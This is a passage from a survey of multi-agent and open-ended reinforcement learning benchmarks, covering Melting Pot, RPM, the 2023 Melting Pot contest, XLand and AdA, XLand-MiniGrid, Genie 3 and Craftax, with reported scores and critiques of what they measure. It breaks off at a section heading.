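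Prosocial A3C agents earned 20.0 when playing with each other, while selfish ones earned 7.1. In a scenario that puts a single focal agent among seven bots that always cooperate, the selfish agent earned 30.9 and the prosocial one 5.7. The focal agent does best there by exploiting the bots, whose losses don't count toward the score. A high score in Melting Pot is therefore evidence that an agent copes well with strangers, but not necessarily that it cooperates with them. Leibo and colleagues also measured how the bots did, and on average they did better with prosocial agents.

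The tests with identical copies also show that agents can become too specialised. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules around to keep two chains of reactions going. Agents trained with OPRE, an algorithm designed for games with several players, earned 237.9 each when they played as a group, but 1.5 each when every player was a copy of one of them. Each agent had specialised, so a team of copies got almost nothing done. Melting Pot draws the focal players at random from the trained group to discourage this fixed division of labour.

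Agapiou and colleagues repeated the experiments for version 2.0, with three training runs per game instead of one. The results were broadly similar. Scores were close to random in the cooking games, Running with Scissors and Capture the Flag. Prosocial agents lost overall but won in several games that punish selfishness, such as Clean Up and Commons Harvest: Open. But V-MPO had come first and A3C last in 2021, whereas a slightly modified A3C now came first. They think this was mainly because they had added reward rescaling, which V-MPO already had the first time. If so, a small engineering detail mattered more than the sophistication of the method, as with Procgen.

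### Did practice against equals act as a curriculum?

Exploiters sometimes did worse than agents that had never seen the test. Leibo and colleagues suggest that in King of the Hill, a team game, exploiters learn nothing because the bots are strong from the start and beat them constantly. Agents that train against each other face opponents that start out as weak as they are, which gives them an autocurriculum.

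The scores only weakly support this explanation. A team gains a point for each step it holds the hill and loses one for each step its opponents hold it, so the worst possible score is around −1,000.

| Opponents | Exploiter (A3C, trained on the test) | A3C, trained against itself | V-MPO, trained against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-MPO bots with normal rewards | −990 | −970 | −3 |
| A3C bots with a reward for knocking out opponents | −991 | −895 | 628 |

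Most of V-MPO's advantage over the exploiters seems to come from the algorithm, not from practice against equals. The exploiters used A3C, and A3C agents that trained against each other did only slightly better than the exploiters. V-MPO might also have failed if it had practised only against the strong bots, but nobody trained a V-MPO exploiter to test this. A result from version 2.0 also suggests that the algorithm matters. In Running with Scissors, exploiters using the modified A3C learned nothing useful, and Agapiou and colleagues got strong results just by replacing them with OPRE exploiters.

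### RPM: practising with old versions of the group

*RPM* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for training agents to handle unfamiliar partners, the problem Melting Pot poses. Agents that learn together improve at about the same rate, so a good agent has only good partners to practise with. RPM, short for ranked policy memory, brings back weaker policies from earlier in training as practice partners.

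After each update, the program saves the agents' policies in bins according to the group's training score. One bin might hold policies from groups that scored between 4 and 5, and the next those from groups that scored between 5 and 6. Before some episodes, the program replaces every player's policy by picking a random bin for each player and then a policy from that bin, so a beginner can play alongside an expert. The current agents learn from the resulting games.

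In Stag Hunt, a game in which players gain most by hunting together, the memory ended up with more than 600 policies from the low-scoring early period of training. Picking from all the saved policies at random would mostly select these low-scoring ones. Picking a skill group first, and then a policy within it, gives each level of skill the same chance.

Qiu and colleagues added RPM to MAPPO, a version of PPO for groups of agents, trained it on six Melting Pot games for 200 million frames each, and tested it on one scenario per game. RPM beat ordinary MAPPO by about 402% on average. This figure probably overstates the improvement, because MAPPO scored very low in several scenarios, where even a small gain is a large percentage. A standard form of self-play, using the same saved policies, was competitive in Stag Hunt and Clean Up but did poorly in three of the other games.

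The results also depend on the width of the drawers. In Prisoner's Dilemma, the best width gave a test score of 10.56 and the worst gave 4.24, while picking saved policies at random gave 9.78. In Pure Coordination, where players score by choosing the same colour, the best width gave 0.76 and random picking gave 0.22. Qiu and colleagues say it takes several attempts to find a good width. They compare widths using scores with the held-out bots, so part of the gain may come from tuning the method to the test.

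RPM is a curriculum over partners, but a crude one, because it doesn't estimate which partners the agents would learn most from. The partners are also limited to earlier versions of the agents in the group, so if none of them became a bully during training, the agents can't practise with one.

### The 2023 contest

Researchers from the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind ran a Melting Pot contest at the NeurIPS 2023 conference, according to AIcrowd, which hosted it. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues describe its subject in *Melting Pot Contest* as cooperation with new partners in situations the agents could not foresee. Twenty-three teams took part. In the final round, each could enter up to three sets of agents, which the organisers tested on 51 held-out scenarios, usually for 80 episodes each.

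The winner had written its agents' behaviour by hand for the particular games, according to the organisers' report, cited in *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). This resulted from the contest's design. Entrants knew the games and could practise on them freely, and Agapiou and colleagues had said that "anything goes" in training. With a fixed map and known rules, a person can work out a decent strategy and program it. Hand-written programs also led the early stages of Neural MMO's first 2022 contest, but trained agents later overtook them.

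Tešić and colleagues then asked whether the top entries were good at cooperating. They labelled every scenario with the social abilities it calls for, such as following a convention, and estimated each entry's level of each ability from its pattern of scores. An entry can therefore get credit for doing well on the scenarios that need cooperation, even if its total score is low.

The top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that needed no cooperative ability, and some lower-scoring entries seemed to be better cooperators. Tešić and colleagues suspect that at least one leading team concentrated on games in which cooperation brought little advantage. This is plausible because visitors can often do best by exploiting the bots. The analysis depends on people labelling the scenarios correctly, and Tešić and colleagues want better labels that overlap less. The contest's ranking should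 not be read as a ranking of cooperative skill, which the organisers had wanted to measure.

### Bartering for fruit

Melting Pot 2.0 includes a trading game, Fruit Market, based on an experiment in a 2022 paper on emergent bartering by Johanson and colleagues. Half the players are apple farmers, who harvest apples easily but get more reward from eating bananas. The other half are banana farmers, for whom the reverse is true. Players carry fruit, get hungry, and tire when they cross water.

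To trade, a player picks an action such as "I offer two apples for one banana". If a nearby player is making the matching offer and both have the fruit, the simulator makes the swap. There is no money and no central market like Neural MMO's, so players have to meet to trade, and a price is the ratio at which they are willing to exchange fruit.

Johanson and colleagues found that agents learned to trade and that their prices responded to supply and demand as basic economics predicts. When a fruit was plentiful in one part of the map and rare in another, the agents settled on a lower price where it was plentiful. Some agents then learned to buy fruit where it was cheap and carry it to where it was expensive, although nobody had assigned them the role of merchant.

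The designers made trade much easier. They gave each player a skill that didn't match its tastes, so players could gain from trading from the start. They made offers a ready-made action, and the simulator carries out both halves of a swap together, so agents never had to learn whether to trust a trading partner. Johanson and colleagues also varied these choices and found that the rewards, the trading actions and the agents' design could each help or prevent trade. The experiment is good evidence that learning agents can discover prices. It is weaker evidence that they would specialise without being told to, which Neural MMO's developers had hoped for, though the merchants are the best sign that they might.

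Agents face a harder task in Melting Pot's test scenarios. In one, a single apple farmer joins 11 bots that already trade at a going rate. The farmer must grow apples and sell them at that rate, even if it got used to a different one in training.

### Can the suite keep growing?

People designed almost everything in Melting Pot, and the bots stop learning before the tests begin. The suite doesn't produce new challenges on its own, so it isn't open-ended.

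Leibo and colleagues argued that Melting Pot could keep growing with little human effort. Building a new single-player test takes about as much work as building a new video game, but in a multiplayer game, new co-players are enough to make a new test, and a learning algorithm can do much of the work of creating them. Better algorithms will produce better bots, which will make harder tests for the next generation of agents. Researchers outside DeepMind can also add scenarios, since the code is open.

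Melting Pot tripled in size between 2021 and 2022, but the number of scenarios per game rose only from about four to about five, so most of the growth came from new games, which people had to build. Learning algorithms reduced the work of making tests, but designers still had to decide what kinds of unfamiliar partners the bots should be.

The suite shows little sign of growth since then. In 2025, Tešić and colleagues still described over 50 games and more than 250 scenarios, the same figures as in 2022. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a newer platform for games in which players compete and cooperate at once, also cites the 2022 version. The cycle in which new agents become the next set of bots seems not to have started by late 2026, at least in the public suite.

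Some researchers use Melting Pot's games without testing agents with unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), which tests a method for agents that communicate, trains and evaluates on four of the games and leaves out the test scenarios because its subject is cooperation among familiar partners. That is a reasonable choice, but a good result "on Melting Pot" may therefore not show how well agents perform with unfamiliar partners.

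*SocialJax*, a suite from 2025, rebuilds social dilemmas of this kind to run much faster on graphics cards. To check that each game is a dilemma, it plots what a player earns from cooperating and from defecting as the number of other cooperators changes. Faster games would make it practical to train many more bots, but researchers would still have to decide what the bots should be like.

Researchers now also test language model agents with unfamiliar partners. In *The Concordia Contest*, which followed the 2023 competition, agents must cooperate through conversation despite competing interests and misunderstandings. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) uses the contest to study how well such agents adapt. Because the world is made of text, a designer can describe a new partner in a paragraph,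 whereas Melting Pot's designers had to find a reward and train a bot.

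## XLand: generated worlds, games and opponents

XLand, also from DeepMind, varies the players, maps and rules, whereas Melting Pot varies the players and mostly keeps the maps and rules fixed. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues introduced XLand in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) to find out whether an agent that practises enough different games can play new ones without further training. Up to three players walk around a three-dimensional world, carry objects and get in each other's way.

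### World, game and co-players

"Task" means more in XLand than in Neural MMO, where it is only the goal an agent receives. An XLand task has three parts:

task = (a world, one goal for each player, a policy for each co-player)

The world consists of the terrain, the starting positions of the players and objects, and one of two gadgets for each player. One gadget freezes an object in place for five seconds. The other, the tagging gadget, removes an object or player for three seconds and then returns it to where it started. The players' goals together make up the game. An episode lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes.

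Changing the world, the game or the co-players can change what the agent should do. Suppose the agent and one co-player both want to hold a purple sphere or a yellow sphere. On open ground, the agent should walk to the nearer one. If walls hide the spheres, it has to remember the way. If the co-player runs off with the purple sphere, the agent should go for the yellow one. If the co-player tags everyone it sees, the agent should hide from it or tag it first.

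In the 2021 version, an agent sees an image from its own viewpoint and a description of its own goal. It doesn't see the other players' goals or its own reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

### Building a world from tiles

The terrain is a grid of tiles, which include flat floors at six heights, ramps and diagonal pieces. An algorithm called Wave Function Collapse fills the grid one cell at a time. It picks a cell, chooses a tile for it at random, and then updates which tiles can still go in the remaining cells, so that, for example, a ramp connects to the floors around it. The largest connected area becomes the playable part of the map. The generator then scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, each black, purple or yellow. Stooke and colleagues estimate that a 9 × 9 grid allows more than 10¹⁶ different terrains.

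The generator can also change a few tiles in an existing world, which Procgen cannot do. Stooke and colleagues used this feature to make harder terrain. They gave an agent one fixed goal, to get near a yellow cube, and started it in an empty room. The program repeatedly altered a world from the training set and let the agent play the result 100 times. If the agent scored at least once but in fewer than half of the episodes, the program added the new world to the training set. As the agent improved, the worlds developed long paths, forks, narrow ledges and hidden cubes. Stooke and colleagues took worlds from every stage of this process to get terrain ranging from simple to complicated.

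### Goals made from "and" and "or"

XLand builds its goals from predicates, as Neural MMO 2.0 does, but here each one is either true (1) or false (0). A predicate states that a player or object is near, on, holding or seeing something, or that it isn't. A goal consists of one or more *options*. The agent must meet every predicate in an option, but it needs to satisfy only one option. Its reward at each step is

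reward = max over options of ( min over the predicates in that option )

The minimum is 1 only if every predicate in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if any option is complete. For example, Stooke and colleagues describe a goal with two options:

- Hold a purple sphere and be near a yellow sphere.
- Be near a yellow sphere and see an opponent who isn't holding it.

| Situation | Option with the purple sphere | Option with the opponent | Reward |
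|---|---|---|---|
| The agent holds the purple sphere far from the yellow one and sees an empty-handed opponent | min(1, 0) = 0 | min(0, 1, 1) = 0 | 0 |
| The agent stands by the yellow sphere with nothing in its hands and sees an empty-handed opponent | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 1, 1) = 1 | 1 |
| The opponent then picks up the yellow sphere, still close by | min(0, 1) = 0 | min(1, 1, 0) = 0 | 0 |
| The agent picks up the purple sphere | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(1, 1, 0) = 0 | 1 |

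Completing both options at once still pays only 1, so the most an agent can earn in an episode is 900.

Hide and seek needs one predicate per player. The seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is for the seeker not to see it, so exactly one of them gets a reward at each step. If the seeker has the hider in view for 300 of the 900 steps, it scores 300 and the hider scores 600.

Stooke and colleagues also measure how competitive a game is. They list every combination of true and false predicates and discard the ones in which nobody gets a reward. Competitiveness is the share of the remaining combinations in which some players get a reward and others don't. It is 1 for hide and seek and 0 if everyone has the same goal. If one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and the other wants to be near a yellow pyramid, both succeed in one of the three remaining combinations and only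 one succeeds in the other two, so the competitiveness is 2/3. The measure is crude, because neither player in that game needs to stop the other.

With about 200 predicates and up to three options of three predicates each, there are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games. Unlike players in Neural MMO, XLand's players don't get hungry, can't buy or sell anything, and keep nothing when the episode ends. The 2021 version also has no crafting. Objects are scarce only when two players want the same one, which can easily happen because the test worlds contain just one object of each shape and colour.

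### How the 2021 agents trained

Most random tasks in such a large space are useless to a given agent, because it either can't score at all or already scores well. Stooke and colleagues addressed this by combining three processes that change an agent's policy over seconds, its training tasks over hours and the whole population of agents over days.

**Filtering the tasks.** The program generates a candidate task and plays it ten times with the current agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. With the example settings that Stooke and colleagues give, it rejects the task in any of these cases:

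1. The agent scores more than 450 in any of its ten episodes, so the task is too easy.
2. The agent doesn't reliably beat the random player by more than 2 points, so the task is too hard.
3. The random player averages 5 points or more, so the task takes little skill.

The agent trains on the remaining tasks using V-MPO, which Melting Pot also used. Unlike regret, this test needs no estimate of the best possible score, but it rejects every task on which the agent scores nothing, including tasks the agent was about to learn.

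**Adjusting the filter.** Filter settings that suit a beginner may hold back an expert, so Stooke and colleagues used *population-based training*. They trained a population of agents, each with its own filter settings and learning rate. From time to time, the program compares two agents. If one is clearly better, the program replaces the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one, including its current tasks, and slightly changes the copy's settings.

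When a population finishes training, its best agent becomes the teacher for the next generation. The new agents start by partly imitating it, and it also joins the pool of co-players. The pool begins with only two players, one that stands still and one that moves at random, so later generations train with much better co-players.

The first two generations trained with a different reward, called *self reward-play*:

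reward = | goal reward now − goal reward one step earlier |

The agent earns 1 each time its goal changes from unmet to met, or from met to unmet. If the goal is to have a cube on the blue floor, the agent earns a point for putting it there and another for taking it off. This reward teaches the agent to interact with objects, whereas an agent with the ordinary reward risks losing points by touching anything. But this reward doesn't teach the agent to keep a goal satisfied, so later generations switched to the ordinary one.

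### Comparing agents across unlike tasks

Agents are hard to compare when one task allows 800 points and another only 40, because the average mostly reflects tasks with higher possible scores. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide each score by the best result that any mixture of their existing agents achieves for that goal. They then compute percentiles of each agent's normalised scores across tasks. If the 10th percentile is 0.5, the agent has a normalised score of at least 0.5 on 90% of tasks.

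They stop at the 50th percentile because they care more about avoiding failure than about excelling at a few games. Suppose agent A scores 1 on 45% of tasks and 0.1 on the rest, while agent B scores 0.4 on every task. A has the higher average (0.505 to 0.4), but B counts as better because every percentile up to the 50th is 0.1 for A and 0.4 for B. To win the comparison, an agent has to be at least as good at all of these percentiles and better at at least one, so often neither agent wins.

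The final test used 1,678 combinations of world and game that the agents had not trained on, each with seven different co-players, for a total of 11,746 tasks.

| Agent | Tasks with any reward | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| After generation 2 | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| After generation 5 | 95% | 82% | 112% |

The median can exceed 100% because scores are measured against a fixed set of earlier agents. Most of the tasks on which the final agent scored nothing required it to make its opponent hold an object or stand on a certain floor. Stooke and colleagues concluded that a human couldn't solve any of them either.

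### What the task filter contributed

Stooke and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which mattered. In a setup like the third generation's, with 20 billion steps per agent, removing the task filter lowered the 10th percentile score by about 65%. Replacing population-based training with a fixed set of settings lowered the best agent's score by about 20%. Simplifying the network as well lowered it by roughly another 30%.

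The choice of tasks therefore mattered more than anything else they tested. Agents that started from scratch needed even more help. They earned some reward on 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps with the filter and self reward-play, but learned nothing useful without either. On Procgen, where agents learned reasonably well from random levels, replay helped much less. We can't compare the two gains directly, but it makes sense for a filter to help more when a larger share of the tasks is useless.

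Unlike Procgen, XLand also lets researchers check whether the chosen tasks got harder. In later generations, the filter picked more competitive games with fewer options, and agents had to change more things in the world before they received any reward, although no one programmed this shift. The co-players also got stronger, partly because each generation added a better agent to the pool.

Stooke and colleagues tested whether training in generations helped by continuing to train generation 4 alongside generation 5. Generation 5 still overtook generation 4, so replacing the agents helped more than training the old ones for longer.

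### Capture the flag, hide and seek, and a hole in the ground

Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. The final agent averaged 585 points on them, which is at least 65% of the best possible score.

In capture the flag, each player has to bring the opponent's cube to its own base while its own cube is also there. The best agent from generation 4 could reach the opponent's base but often got lost on the way back or was tagged. The generation 5 agent usually got back. In hide and seek, the generation 4 agent moved erratically when hiding, and when seeking it stood still once it had found the hider. The generation 5 agent ran up a ramp to the far side of a platform when hiding, and followed close behind the hider when seeking.

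These are descriptions of how the agents played, so Stooke and colleagues also ran a more systematic test. They saved 13 versions of the agent during generation 5 and had every version play hide and seek against every other in 1,000 worlds. Later versions were better in both roles, with hiders and seekers taking turns to improve, although the versions had never trained against each other. This looks like the back-and-forth in OpenAI's hide-and-seek, but the agents must have learned the skills in other games. Some training games had given the agent a similar goal, to see another player who was busy with something else. The test is good evidence that the agents could apply familiar skills in a new game, which is a weaker ability than learning a new game from scratch.

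In one task that the agent failed, it had to build a ramp across a chasm to reach its target. It walked into the chasm instead and couldn't get out. The generator never makes places that a player can't leave, so the agent had no chance to learn during training that it could get trapped. It also failed when it had to build several ramps, and when a co-player was following it and it had to lead that player onto a certain floor.

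The agent did build a single ramp in another task. It threw objects around until a slab landed against a ledge, froze the slab with its gadget and walked up. Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the throwing may just be what the agent does when it lacks a strategy.

### What 100 million extra steps were worth

Stooke and colleagues then trained the finished agent for another 100 million steps on individual hand-written tasks. This took about 30 minutes per task and used neither the task filter nor population-based training. They compared the results with 900 points, the maximum for any XLand task.

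| Agent | Share of 900 points |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch for 100 million steps | 9% |
| Finished agent, no extra training | 39% |
| Finished agent plus 100 million steps | 77% |

The reported average improvement over the finished agent was 340%, although the average score only doubled. Presumably some tasks started with scores near zero, where a small gain is a large percentage. The agent learned to lead the co-player onto the target floor, which it had failed to do before. Agents trained from scratch earned no reward on most of the tasks.

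The comparison with training from scratch does not count the billions of steps the finished agent had already taken. It still shows that general practice made later learning much faster, which is what a curriculum should do. XLand's agents learned games that were new to them, whereas Neural MMO's generalist agents had already practised their test games.

### XLand 2.0: rules the agent has to discover

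The 2021 agent had to handle each new task immediately, but some tasks cannot be solved without trying things out. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand to test whether an agent could learn during a task.

XLand 2.0's main addition is the *production rule*, which has a condition and a result. For example, when a yellow sphere is near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The designers can hide all or part of a rule. The agent may see only that a rule exists, or it may see which objects are involved but not what to do with them.

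An episode consists of several *trials* of the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after every trial, but the agent keeps its memory until the episode ends. In one test task, Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start of a trial. Bringing the right pair of objects together creates the cube, while bringing the wrong pair together destroys objects the agent needs and ruins the trial. An agent that tries the wrong pair in the first trial can avoid it in the second, and by the third it can go straight to the right one.

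Training has to make it worthwhile for the agent to use an early trial to gather information, even if that trial earns less reward. Bauer and colleagues therefore train the agent on its reward over the whole episode and tell it how many trials remain. Unlike the 2021 agent, it also sees its own reward, so it can tell which attempts worked. The network's weights do not change during the test, so all the learning happens in the agent's memory. Researchers call this *meta-reinforcement learning* because the agent has learned how to learn.

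The generator builds each task backwards from the goal. If the goal is to hold a black cube, it might add a rule that makes a black cube from a yellow sphere and a purple pyramid, then a rule that makes the purple pyramid from something else, up to four rules deep. It puts only the starting objects and up to ten distractors on the map. It also adds dead-end rules that use up needed objects, so an agent can't succeed by combining everything it finds.

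These chains are a kind of crafting, but they last for seconds and start again with every trial, so an agent can't build up better tools over a long game. Goals are simpler than in 2021, with a single predicate and no options. Bauer and colleagues estimate that the system allows more than 10⁴⁰ different tasks. For most of their training, they used a prepared pool of 25 billion tasks, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games.

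### Choosing tasks for AdA

Bauer and colleagues call their agent AdA, short for Adaptive Agent. They tried two ways of choosing its tasks, both of which extend earlier methods.

*No-op filtering* adapts the 2021 filter by comparing the agent with a player that does nothing. It is more lenient about hard tasks, requiring the agent to beat the idle player in only one of ten episodes or do worse than it in three. The agent's scores must also vary a little. The filter rejects a task if the agent reaches 40% of the trial's length in more than five of the ten episodes.

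The alternative is a form of Prioritized Level Replay, the method from Procgen. It keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks that seem to have the most left to teach:

1. With probability 0.2, the agent trains on a task from the archive.
2. Otherwise, the program draws a random new task, and the agent plays it without learning from it.
3. The program scores the new task by the agent's average error in predicting value.
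4. If this score is higher than the lowest in the archive, the new task replaces the one with the lowest score.

The program counts prediction errors only from the last trial. Early errors are normal because the agent is still finding out how the task works, but large errors in the last trial are a sign that it hasn't worked the task out. Episodes with fewer trials tend to end with larger errors, so the program also compares each score with those of other episodes that had the same number of trials.

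Both methods did much better than random sampling, and replay did best, especially when the agent had many trials to adapt. Under both methods, the tasks started simple and got more complex as the agent improved, for example by including more rules. Bauer and colleagues tested each method with one training run, saying that results varied little between runs.

### Memory, size and variety

Tests of AdA's other components show that a good curriculum was necessary but not sufficient.

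| What Bauer and colleagues varied | What they found |
|---|---|
| Type of memory | A plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into a fixed-size summary, hardly adapted. Networks that can look back at individual moments did, and a Transformer did best. |
| Length of memory, from 600 to 4,200 steps | Longer memories helped, mostly on the hardest tasks and with more trials. |
| Size of the Transformer, from 6 to 265 million parameters | Larger networks scored higher and gained more from extra trials. |
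| Learning from a teacher for the first 4 billion steps | Without a teacher, the 265-million-parameter network did worse than one with 23 million. With a teacher, it did clearly better. |
| Number of training tasks, 200 million or 25 billion | The larger pool gave better results, particularly for the larger network. |
| Number of trials in training, up to 6 or up to 24 | Agents that had trained on up to 6 trials stopped improving after about 13. Training on up to 24 let them continue for more than 30 minutes. |

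On Procgen, 10,000 levels were enough to close the gap between training and test scores, but in XLand, surprisingly, an agent still gained from having more than 200 million tasks. These totals overstate the variety, though, because many XLand tasks combine the same worlds and games. The smaller pool's 200 million tasks came from only 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games.

Bauer and colleagues also compared equally large pools of training tasks that differed in complexity. Agents gained less from larger networks when the tasks were simple, so adding more tasks of the same kind is unlikely to help indefinitely.

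### AdA and human players

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 30 hand-written tasks and compared it with 100 people, who first practised the controls on 23 other tasks. People can't clear their memories between episodes, so each person attempted each test task once, with a fixed number of trials between one and eight. On average, about 19 people attempted each combination of task and number of trials.

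Both AdA and the people improved with more trials, and AdA improved at least as steeply, especially over the first few. AdA improved with extra trials on more than 80% of 1,000 automatically generated test tasks.

This supports the claim that AdA adapts as quickly as people do, within this game. AdA's absolute scores are harder to compare with people's, because the human players reported lag and AdA had the advantage in tasks that needed precise control. People could also solve a small set of tasks that AdA couldn't. In one of them, Spacer Tool, the player must use one object to move another, which very rarely comes up in XLand.

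AdA and the human players also had very different preparation. After learning from a teacher, AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which is more than 400 years of play at 7.5 steps per second of game time. The human players had everyday experience with objects and a short tutorial.

### Two players, one goal

Bauer and colleagues trained a separate agent on an equal mix of single-player tasks and tasks in which two players share a goal. Every 500 million steps, they added a copy of the agent to a pool of co-players, which initially contained a player that acts at random. Replay selected the world, game and co-player together, so the curriculum covered partners as well as tasks. RPM, the method from Melting Pot, selected partners by skill level alone.

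The agent improved with more trials on almost 90% of held-out tasks. In one task, two copies of it learned to pass objects over a wall and split the work. They were rewarded only for reaching the shared goal, not for dividing the work.

To measure the benefit of teamwork, Bauer and colleagues picked 216 test tasks that one player could solve alone. Two copies of the agent playing together scored much higher than one copy paired with a player that acted at random. They take this as evidence of division of labour, which is plausible, but a random partner can also lower the score by knocking objects about or triggering a dead-end rule. A partner that stood still would have been a fairer comparison.

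The partners in this experiment were copies of the agent, so it doesn't test how the agent would perform with unfamiliar partners, as Melting Pot does. Bauer and colleagues also didn't train AdA on competitive games, which had been a large part of XLand in 2021.

### Is the learning open-ended?

Stooke and colleagues describe their training as an open-ended process in which "the agent never stops learning". Two results support this claim. Generation 5 still beat generation 4 after equal training time, and AdA was still improving after its final week of training.

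However, both experiments stopped while the agents were still learning, so they don't show that learning would have continued indefinitely. Stooke and colleagues accept that the process is limited by what the environment can express and by the size of the network. Hughes and colleagues estimate that the novelty of XLand 2.0 began to level off after about a month, which also suggests a limit.

The number of possible tasks is a poor measure of this. Designers chose the three colours, the handful of shapes, the tiles, the gadgets and the list of predicates, and the generator can only rearrange them. Much of this rearranging adds nothing new to learn. When Stooke and colleagues measure how balanced a game is, they assume that swapping colours doesn't change its difficulty. Under that assumption, a task about a yellow sphere and the same task about a purple one pose the same challenge but count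 as two tasks.

The chasm illustrates the limit better than any count. Agents could have practised in 10¹⁶ terrains without ever falling into a hole they couldn't get out of, because the connection rules forbid such holes. A person would have had to change the generator to include them.

Co-players are the exception, because each generation adds a player whose behaviour nobody designed by hand. They are the most open-ended part of XLand, but AdA's best-known results come from an agent that trained alone.

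### XLand-MiniGrid

DeepMind never released XLand, so researchers elsewhere couldn't repeat these experiments. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) is an open alternative that keeps the idea of production rules but replaces the 3D world with a small 2D grid. The agent sees the tiles around it and can turn, move, and pick up and put down objects. If it puts a blue pyramid next to a purple square, for example, they might become a red circle, which it then has to place beside a green circle.

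The generator builds each task backwards from a goal as a chain of rules, as in XLand 2.0, and adds distractors and dead ends. The suite includes sets of at least a million tasks at four levels of complexity, and the hardest tasks have up to 18 rules. By default, the agent cannot see the rules or goals, so it has to discover both.

The published version supports only one agent, so it can't be used to study how opponents create a curriculum. It has no goals that combine several conditions, and its only terrain is a few fixed room layouts with movable doors. It therefore tests learning by experiment, the problem studied in XLand 2.0.

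Nikulin and colleagues trained a simple meta-learning agent using PPO with a recurrent memory. It scored well below the best possible on all but the easiest tasks, and did badly at the 20th percentile. They then trained it on the most complex set for a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA's main run, and its scores were still well below the best possible. The agent did much worse on types of goal held out from training, even in the simplest set.

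Fast simulation alone is not enough to reproduce AdA, as the trillion-step run shows, but according to the project's page on PyPI, a library of Python packages, users can now do so in days because a trillion steps take less than two days. AdA also had a much larger network, a Transformer memory, a teacher and a curriculum, and the plain recurrent network that Bauer and colleagues tested hardly adapted either. Fast simulation makes it quicker to test which of these matters.

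### Worlds from Genie

A neural network that generates the world could avoid the limits of a fixed set of tiles. In August 2025, Google DeepMind announced Genie 3, which takes a written description and generates, frame by frame, a world that a player can move around in. DeepMind tested SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in video games, in some of these worlds. In November 2025 it also tested a successor, SIMA 2, in Genie 3 worlds and reported that the agent could make sense of surroundings it had never seen.

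Such a generator could produce a chasm, or anything else a person can describe. But XLand's curriculum was possible because its simulator tracks where every object is, so it can calculate the reward exactly and compare an agent with a random player over thousands of tasks. A world made of images has no such record, so something else has to judge from the images whether the agent succeeded. In 2025, Genie 3's worlds also stayed consistent for only a few minutes, and DeepMind listed interaction between several independent agents as an unsolved problem. Genie 3 therefore offered far more varied places than XLand, but not yet XLand's variety of opponents.

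## Craftax and its multi-agent versions

XLand's agents practise on billions of short tasks, whereas Craftax is one long game in which the goals stay the same and the maps change. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman et al., 2024) combines two older games. It takes gathering, crafting, hunger and thirst from Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. The descent through increasingly dangerous floors comes from NetHack, which has about fifty dungeon floors and usually takes people years to beat.

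Craftax's designers first rebuilt Crafter alone, as Craftax-Classic. A PPO agent earned about 90% of the possible reward there after a billion steps, so they made the full game much harder. One of the designers, who knew the rules well, needed about five hours of play to complete every achievement in a single run, even with unlimited time to think before each action.

### Nine floors and 67 achievements

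Ladders connect the game's nine floors. For every episode, the generator makes new floors from Perlin noise, as in Neural MMO, and adds rooms. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 tiles around it, and an episode can last up to 100,000 steps.

| Floor | Name | One of its enemies | Enemy's health | Damage per hit | Reward for arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overworld | Zombie | 5 | 2 | none |
| 1 | Dungeon | Orc soldier | 7 | 3 | 3 |
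| 2 | Gnomish Mines | Gnome warrior | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Sewers | Lizard | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Vaults | Knight | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | Troll Mines | Troll | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 6 | Fire Realm | Pig man | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | Ice Realm | Frost troll | 24 | 9 | 8 |
| 8 | Graveyard | Necromancer, with waves of earlier enemies | – | – | 8 |

The ladder down to the Gnomish Mines opens only after the agent has killed eight orcs on the floor above. The Mines are dark, so the agent has to place torches to see. In the Fire and Ice Realms, enemies block 90% of physical damage, so the agent needs magic or an enchanted weapon. According to *SCALAR* (2026), iron is 1.5 times rarer than in Craftax-Classic and diamond is five times rarer, and the surface may have no diamonds.

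Agents have to learn skills in a certain order because better materials require better tools. An agent needs wood to make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, the wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) gives success rates for an agent that practised many separate goals for a billion steps. The agent collected one stone in 96% of attempts and seven stones in 94%, but a sapphire in only 1%, because a sapphire requires better tools and a trip underground, while extra stones only take more of the same work.

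The reward also encourages agents to go down. Each achievement pays once per episode, and harder ones pay more. There are 25 basic achievements worth 1 point, 18 intermediate ones worth 3, 15 advanced ones worth 5 and nine very advanced ones worth 8:

25 × 1 + 18 × 3 + 15 × 5 + 9 × 8 = 226

An agent also loses 0.1 reward for each point of health lost and gains 0.1 for each point recovered. In early tests every achievement was worth 1, and agents learned to stay out of the dungeon because they usually died soon after entering it. Under the new rewards, the stronger agents went underground more often and defeated fewer zombies, which live only on the surface.

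The game shuffles the effects of its six potion colours every episode, which gives 720 possible arrangements. An agent has to find out what each colour does by drinking it, a small version of the hidden rules in XLand 2.0. No other rule changes between episodes, and the creatures, recipes and goals stay the same.

### The best scores so far

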